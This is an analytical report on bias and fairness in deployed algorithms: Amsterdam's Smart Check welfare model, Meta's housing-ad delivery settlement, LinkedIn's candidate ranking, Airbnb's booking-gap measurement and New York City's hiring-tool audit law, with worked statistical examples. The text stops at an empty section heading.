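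### Which group did the first model disadvantage?

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. For the first version of the model, the results by nationality were:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
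|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who should not have been flagged. Dividing the first number by the second shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants should not have been flagged, so the base rate, the share who should have been flagged, was about 60%. The same shares for Dutch applicants were about 53% and 47%. These base rates are close to those in the training data and far above 7%, so the table is a guide to the differences between groups but not to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

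Because the two groups had different base rates, the model looked biased against one or the other depending on the measure. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Biased labels would distort these error rates, as with the arrest records behind the COMPAS figures. If staff had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants' applications as suspicious, the model treated those applicants worse than the table suggests.

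The city chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of each whole group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency. Staff can calculate the chosen measure by checking only the flagged applications, which is a practical advantage over the false positive rate.

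Wrongly flagging the same share of applicants in each group can still leave innocent people at unequal risk. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.70%, their false positive rate (the share of innocent applicants flagged) would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

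### Correcting the model by reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

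The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

The team knew that the project would end unless they could correct the model, so they reweighted the training data by nationality. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe a standard way to do this, which the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders developed. Each case gets a weight equal to the number of such cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number there really are. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 54% of which staff labelled worth investigating, the weights would be:

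| | Real number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 216 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 184 | 1.15 |
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 324 | 1.08 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 276 | 0.92 |

Reweighting lowers the share of cases worth investigating from 60% to 54% in the non-Western group and raises it from 50% to 54% in the Western group. This makes features that act as proxies for nationality less useful to a model for predicting which cases are worth investigating. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

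In tests, the correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

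Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighting can shift a burden from one group to another. In one set-up, a minority made up 20% of the data and had a higher base rate than the majority. After reweighting, the model flagged 11.1% of the minority, down from 12.6%, and 9.0% of the majority, up from 8.5%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

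These simulated models used each person's group as an input. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so the weights could affect its output only through other features, such as assets or addresses. The researchers caution that the effects on different groups may be harder to predict in that case, which might be why the correction for nationality made things worse for parents.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, dates its start to April. Staff ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city estimates that the whole project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, but cautions that the total is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work.

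The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

The city gives a more favorable account on its platform. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with the newsroom's finding that the model led to more investigations with the same success rate, which must produce more false positives. The newsroom's version is more convincing because it published its data and code. Neither comparison with caseworkers is firm, though, because the model fully replaced their first check during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, so nobody could compare the model's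 and caseworkers' decisions on the same applications.

Before the pilot, the city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did. Both claims came from tests on past applications, and the pilot did not clearly confirm either of them.

### What went wrong?

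The extra investigations are easier to explain than the bias. Cases worth investigating were more common in Smart Check's training data than among ordinary applicants, so its scores for those applicants were too high. Suppose such cases made up 50% of the training data but only 7% of new applications. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 (0.56/0.44) that an application is worth investigating. New applications start at odds of 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to be worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

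This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities in the training data, and that new applicants differed only in how common such cases were. The 7% is the share that staff flagged, and the true share may be different. But the likely error is so large that these details matter little. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and thinks the city could easily have raised it.

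A higher threshold would have spared people in every group, but not necessarily closed the gaps between them. The reversal may have occurred because the applicants had changed. The city had tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. If nationality was no longer linked to assets or addresses in the same way, weights chosen for the older data could have overcorrected.

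Staff judgments may also have contributed. A flag counts as wrong if the investigator finds nothing, so if investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, flags on those groups would count as wrong more often. That would fit the caseworkers' own results, which showed the same pattern as the pilot. But it can't be the whole explanation, because staff also judged the first model's flags, and those results showed the opposite pattern.

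Chance could also plausibly explain the gap between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the difference would be about 22%. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. With twice as many wrong flags in each group of 800, it would occur only about 3% of the time. The 22% gap, like the gap by nationality, is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

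Even the success in testing is less certain than it looked. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

### The objection to the whole idea

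The people Smart Check would score opposed it before the city first tested it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, learned of the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that such an experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

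The city removed age and some other features in response but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. But they objected to the scoring itself, so improving the features could not resolve their objection.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants overall but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. Nobody can check every such combination, and the smaller the group, the harder it is to tell bias from chance. He also questioned whether a city may use people's past behavior to judge what they will do in future, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

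In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that fairness measures can never replace a court's judgment about discrimination, and that technical corrections alone can't prevent it. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group must be a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A model that found faulty applications no better than caseworkers did would have been hard to justify under this test. Amnesty International wants public bodies to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately, without waiting for the ban it has proposed (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

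Bodaar gives the best argument for Smart Check. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant's home, and it wanted Smart Check to limit checks to the people who needed them. If a city is going to investigate some applicants anyway, it needs a way to choose them, and the caseworkers' choices were biased too. The case for Smart Check therefore depended on it choosing better than the caseworkers, and the pilot did not show that it did.

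### Was stopping it a success?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. The council agreed to the closure in April 2024.

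This can reasonably be called a success of testing. The city decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and performance, assessed both, and stopped before the system entered routine use. The live pilot also revealed problems that tests on stored data had missed. The effort cost less than a quarter of the annual savings the city had hoped for. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

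But the pilot could have been safer and more informative. Because its flags had real consequences, some applicants probably went through needless investigations. The city could instead have run the reweighted model in the background on new applications while caseworkers made the decisions, then checked both sets of flags. This would have allowed a direct comparison without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. The city could also have checked a random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many faulty ones both had missed. All this would have taken more staff time, and a reliable comparison between groups might have needed many more than 1,600 applications.

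The shutdown also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, calls it "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One reason is that a single model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers' biases may differ. But that does not excuse leaving a known human bias uncorrected. Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' bias.

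In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, the city acknowledged that it could not prevent bias entirely because every person has some. A second employee checks every decision on an application, and the city planned a new pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, including applications that staff would not normally investigate. The city does not seem to have published any results.

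## Have online platforms reduced unequal access to housing, jobs and lodging?

Some platforms have reduced the gaps they measure, but there is little evidence that more people found a home or a job as a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed how it delivers US housing ads after the government sued. Outside researchers confirmed in 2025 that the change brought the racial mix of people shown an ad much closer to that of the advertiser's chosen audience. But the ads reached about 10% fewer people for the same money, and a similar change to job and credit ads had little effect. Without a court order, LinkedIn changed how it ranked recruiters' search results, and Airbnb began measuring whether guests of different races were equally able to book. Outsiders can check much less of their work than of Meta's.

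### How an ad can miss people nobody excluded

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults who live within 15 miles of a city center, and sets a budget. The budget rarely covers everyone in that audience, so Meta's software decides who sees the ad. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, all the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

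total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers let Meta bid for them, so Meta's models set all three numbers.

Suppose a rental ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and the model predicts a 3% chance that Anna will click and a 2% chance that Ben will. The ad scores 10 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.4 for Anna and 0.3 for Ben. If the best rival ad scores 0.35 for both, Anna sees the rental ad and Ben doesn't, although their predicted chances of clicking differ by only one percentage point. Over thousands of auctions, a small difference in the predictions for men and women, or for Black and white people, can produce a large difference in who sees the ad.

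Competition between advertisers can have the same effect even if the predictions are equal. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in 2019 that an ad for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women. The same year, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of Facebook ads with identical targeting and found that the race and gender of the people who saw an ad varied with what it showed. An advertiser would not normally notice this, since Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad.

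### What the 2022 settlement required

The US Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The government objected to Meta letting advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, offering a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and using delivery algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who in the audience saw an ad.

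Meta had already restricted targeting after a 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups and replaced its tool for finding similar users with a modified version called Special Ad Audiences. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found the new version still produced demographically skewed audiences. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using it for housing ads. Meta announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022) that it would also drop the tool for job and credit ads.

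The new part of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) concerned ad delivery. It required Meta to build a "Variance Reduction System" that would make the people who saw a housing ad more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, which extended the court's oversight to June 27, 2026. Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, whom it paid. Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department's page on the case describes as the maximum under the act at the time. The required changes mattered far more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

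### Measuring and reducing variance

The settlement compares two sets of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw the ad in question. Both are counted in impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on a screen. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience in those 30 days, so a person who saw 300 ads counts three times as much as one who saw 100. Its delivered share is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

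variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

(This is not the variance of ordinary statistics, which squares the gaps.)

For race, Meta uses four groups. Here is an invented example:

| | Eligible share | Delivered share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Black | 15% | 27% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, or 12%. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression from one group to another narrows the gap for both groups. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 120 of them would have to move to other groups for the shares to match.

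An ad's audience can have a low variance without reflecting the local population. If an advertiser chooses an area where nearly everyone is white, the system is designed to keep the audience nearly all white. The settlement dealt with that problem separately by limiting advertisers' choices.

To reduce variance, Meta multiplies the bid by a new factor. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.5 for Ben raises the rental ad's score from 0.3 to 0.4, so it beats the rival ad's 0.35. A factor of 0.8 for Anna lowers the rental ad's score from 0.4 to 0.34, so it loses. Either change narrows the gap between Ben and Anna, but only raising Ben's score shows the ad to someone who would otherwise have missed it.

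The system measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs, and a machine-learning model then adjusts each bid up or down. The model uses a numerical summary of each person's data and the latest variance measurement, but does not receive their race or sex. It has learned from past ads which adjustments tend to help. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from people's profiles, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Advertisers can't see the adjustments or what they cost.

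### Did Meta meet its targets?

The targets specify how many housing ads must have a variance of no more than 10%, and how many no more than 5%. The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed and the Justice Department had accepted. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and an earlier Guidehouse report give these results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

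| Share of ads with variance of | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Its results for race improved between the two periods, but in late 2023 it was only 1.3 points above the main race target, and a software fault was affecting the measurements. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of users, and the fault made some samples too small. In the data Meta collected, about 10% of samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated how much this could have inflated the results and concluded that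 Meta would still have passed.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the firm worked from totals that Meta had supplied. It tested Meta's methods on artificial data because it didn't have records of individual users. These checks could reveal a mistake in the arithmetic or a flaw in the sampling. But as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and had limited means of checking whether the totals were accurate.

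The targets also don't show how much difference the system made, because many ads might have met them without it. This is plausible for sex. When Imana and colleagues ran 18 ads without the system, 15 had a variance by sex below 5%. That share, 83%, is almost the same as Meta's target of 84.5%. Their ads were not typical housing ads, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the targets for race were harder to meet.

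### An outside test with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once with the system and once without. Meta applies the system to any ad labelled as housing, and its rules require advertisers to label real housing ads. The researchers therefore used six other ads and labelled one copy of each as housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and were chosen because their audiences were likely to be skewed.

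They tested each ad for race and for sex on three separate audiences, which makes 36 pairs of copies. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and appeared about 1,500 times on average. The two copies in each pair went to different but similar groups of people so that the copies would not compete with each other.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build lists of 30,000 people, half Black and half white, with the Black and white voters drawn from different media markets. Meta does report each viewer's media market, so the researchers could use it to identify the viewer's race.

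In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 tests where it fell below 5%. There was much less variance by sex to correct, though the system reduced it further in some cases.

The result for race depends on the Black and white shares of the eligible audience, which outsiders can't see, so the researchers had to estimate them. They used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, since ads will usually be close to their own average. As a separate check, the researchers uploaded the list for each group to Meta and asked how many accounts it had matched. Meta had matched more of the white voters, making the usable audience about 43% Black and 57% white. This is almost the same as the estimate, so the reduction in variance looks real.

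The results were much worse for job and credit ads, which Meta had added to the system voluntarily. The researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad and ran both versions on three audiences. The share of impressions that went to Black users was:

| Label | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

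The eligible share was about 42%, so the job and credit versions still had a variance of at least 13%. These results come from a single ad unrelated to jobs or credit, so they don't show how Meta delivers real job ads. But the system corrected the delivery of the same ad in the housing version. The obvious difference is that the court enforced targets for housing and nobody did for jobs or credit. Meta has not published its targets for job and credit ads, if it has any.

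### The same money reached fewer people

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The extra expense is modest for a landlord, but fewer people looking for a home see each ad unless the landlord spends more.

This creates a risk of levelling down. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men from an evenly split audience. Reaching 500 of each would close the gap by showing the ad to 100 fewer women and 100 more men. Reaching 400 of each would also close it, but 200 fewer women would see the ad and no more men would. Both outcomes count equally under the settlement, because variance depends only on each group's share and no target sets a minimum for the total number of people reached.

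Levelling down does very little for the people who had been missing out, and it occurred in the tests, at least with the hair-product ad. The researchers compared how many people the ad reached in each group across six pairs of ads. In four pairs, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In another, the ad reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other.

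Levelling down can have some value. An unequal distribution can itself be an insult, and a landlord whose ads reach only white people helps to keep a neighborhood white, however many people the ads reach. But fair-housing law is meant to open up homes to people whom sellers and landlords have shut out, and showing the ads to fewer people doesn't help with that. Imana and colleagues recommend a rule that the total audience must not shrink, which would be easy to add.

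The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The budget was only $20 for one day, and the system took a few hours to start working, so larger and longer campaigns may produce different results. The two copies of each ad also faced different competition because they went to different people. None of the ads was for housing, where people's clicking habits and rival advertisers' bids may differ.

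### Gaps in the targets

The settlement also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad, compared with 100 men. Real delivery is unlikely to be so lopsided, but Meta could meet the targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people. Counting the people reached would fix this, and Meta already gives advertisers that number.

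Meta's target also counts every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it appeared 1,000 times or a million. The target allows about a fifth of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race, and these could be the largest ads. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 US political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of the ads' 1.3 billion impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers found no evidence that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers, which would prevent it.

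### A cheaper alternative

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under Meta's system. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

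One likely reason is that each small campaign can be shown to the cheapest viewers within its own group, while Meta's system has to keep correcting a single campaign that drifts toward the people the model would otherwise select. Splitting the budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. But it shows that the loss of reach comes from how Meta built its system, and that fairness doesn't require it.

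Landlords could not easily do this themselves, because they rarely know the race of the people they want to reach and Meta doesn't let them choose an audience by sex for housing ads. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes. That might be harder to defend in court, since it would openly divide money by race and sex, whereas the present system is never given an individual's race. It would also become unwieldy with more groups, because four racial groups and two sexes already require eight campaigns. The researchers present it as a useful comparison, not a finished solution.

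### What Meta kept after June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, but the limits on targeting seem to remain in place. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, describes the rules for US ads about housing, jobs and financial products. Advertisers cannot target people by sex or postcode, exclude places, or target people who resemble their customers. They generally have to include all adults, and any area they target must extend at least 15 miles from its center. Since January 2025, these limits have covered financial products in general, not just credit.

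That guidance dates from a month before the deadline, but little seems to have changed afterwards. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the June 28 and August 1 versions of Meta's help page on these ads. Only two passages differed, and the changes affected menus and a video icon.

It is less clear what happened to the Variance Reduction System. Meta does not seem to have announced whether it still adjusts bids or aims for the same targets. The Justice Department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, although the settlement required a review every four months until mid-2026. Later reports may exist, since the department last updated the page in January 2025. If Meta had turned the system off without announcing it, advertisers and people looking for homes would probably not notice.

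Researchers could test whether Meta has weakened or removed the system by running paired ads again, which takes only an ordinary advertiser's account and $40 per pair. If the copy labelled as housing no longer reached a more balanced audience than the other copy, that would be strong evidence that Meta had done so.

### LinkedIn's search results for recruiters

LinkedIn changed how it ranks job candidates for recruiters. Recruiters pay to search its members, and its software sorts the matches by how likely they are to suit the recruiter. Candidates far down the list may never get a message. Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi of LinkedIn described the change in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019).

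The software scores candidates as before, then reorders them so that the mix of men and women near the top resembles the mix among everyone who matches the search. Suppose 40% of the matches are women. For every k, the top k places must include at least 0.4 × k women and 0.6 × k men, both rounded down. If the five highest-scoring candidates are all men, the first two keep their places. The third place must go to a woman, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to one. The fourth can go to a man, and the fifth must go to a woman. Within each sex, candidates stay in order of their scores.

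LinkedIn tested the adjusted ranking by showing it to some recruiters and the old ranking to others. The results were representative in 95% of searches with the adjusted ranking, compared with 33% with the old one. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the adjusted ranking for all users of its recruiting product worldwide.

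A test with a simultaneous comparison group is good evidence, and better than most companies publish. But the 95% mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. Recruiters were just as active as before, which is more informative because it suggests that the new order did not make the candidates noticeably less suitable. The published results do not show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women, and a recruiter who prefers men can still skip the women on the list.

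Unlike Meta's system, this method can't level down, because a list has a fixed number of places and any place a man loses goes to a woman, or the reverse. But neither method corrects unfairness in the starting pool. If women list fewer skills on their profiles than equally able men, fewer of them will match a search, and LinkedIn's target for women will fall.

Outsiders can study the published algorithm and try it on their own data. Checking LinkedIn's 95% figure is much harder, because they would need to know the sex of everyone who matched each search, including people far down the list. The only evidence that the algorithm worked in practice therefore comes from LinkedIn.

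### Airbnb's measurements of booking success

Much of the unequal treatment on Airbnb comes from hosts, who can turn down guests and may do so because of race. In a 2015 experiment, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent about 6,400 hosts in five US cities booking requests from invented guests whose profiles differed only in their names. Hosts accepted about 50% of the requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% of those from guests with distinctively Black names.

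Airbnb did not ask users their race, so it couldn't tell how common such refusals were among real guests. In 2020 it started Project Lighthouse, developed with the civil rights group Color Of Change, to measure them in the United States. An outside contractor looks at guests' first names and profile photos and records what race it perceives them to be. Perceived race may differ from how guests describe themselves, but it is the right measure here because hosts who discriminate also act on the race they perceive. Before analysing the data, Airbnb groups and alters the records so that nobody can link a perceived race to a particular account.

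The company's main measure is the booking success rate, the share of booking attempts that succeed. In 2021 it was 94.1% for guests perceived as white and 91.4% for guests perceived as Black, a gap of 2.7 points. Attempts by guests perceived as Black therefore failed almost one and a half times as often, 8.6% of the time compared with 5.9%. Discrimination by hosts may not explain the whole gap, because guests also differ in other ways, such as how many reviews they have.

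The 8-point gap in 2015 and the 2.7-point gap in 2021 were measured differently, so they can't be compared to establish whether the gap fell. The 2015 experiment used new accounts with no reviews and covered only requests that a host had to approve. Airbnb's 2021 figure covers real guests, some of whom used Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval. The 2021 figures are better treated as a baseline for judging later changes.

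Since 2018, Airbnb has hidden guests' photos from hosts until a booking is confirmed, and it later made more guests eligible for Instant Book. Both changes should give hosts fewer opportunities to discriminate. But hiding photos doesn't hide names, and names alone were enough to produce the gap in the 2015 experiment.

Few companies measure racial gaps among their own customers, so publishing an unflattering number was a step forward. But outsiders can't recalculate it, because they have neither the booking records nor the data on guests' perceived race. They could repeat the experiment with invented guests, which would test how hosts respond to names but wouldn't measure how often real guests fail to book.

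## Do legally required bias audits of hiring tools work?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results. The law has made public the kind of figures that LinkedIn and Airbnb release only if they choose to. But few employers have posted an audit, many audits reveal little about how the software treats that employer's own applicants, and the city has done little to enforce the law. The main evaluations do not show whether the law has made hiring fairer, and the way it works makes that very hard to find out.

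### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore falls outside the law, even if a competitor has to audit the same software.

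An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts a score above the median as a selection. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the law does not require the employer to offer one.

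The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool, as long as it publishes the number. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers do not have to take "any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles those complaints. Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid unfair employers, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

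### Few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

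The others did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might send its notices by email. It might also have had an audit and hidden a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

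In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the cut-off in the four-fifths rule. The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, although its counts imply about 98%. Both figures are shares of ratios, not of audits that "passed". The 13 different reports averaged about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio may matter a great deal to the group concerned.

Published audits also probably show better results than unpublished ones. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began.

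### What the published audits leave out

A longer search found more audits and worse results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 44 reports by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report estimates that over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, although the law would not cover all of that software.

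In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, since an audit that compares many small groups will sometimes produce one by chance. High ratios are also weak evidence that a tool is fair, because of problems with the underlying data.

Employers that use the same tool are allowed to pool their data, as long as each contributes some or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it can hide differences between employers. An employer that accepts only the top 10% of scores may have a much larger racial gap than one that accepts the top half,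 and a reader usually can't tell how much of the data each employer contributed.

If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no requirements for its quality. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors created scores for imaginary applicants with a random number generator, which does not measure how the tool scores real ones.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small groups are unreliable, but leaving them out removed 20% of all the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, mostly those for Indigenous people. Auditors also calculated the ratios in different ways. In the larger sample, 54% of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most-selected one.

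### How missing data can hide a low ratio

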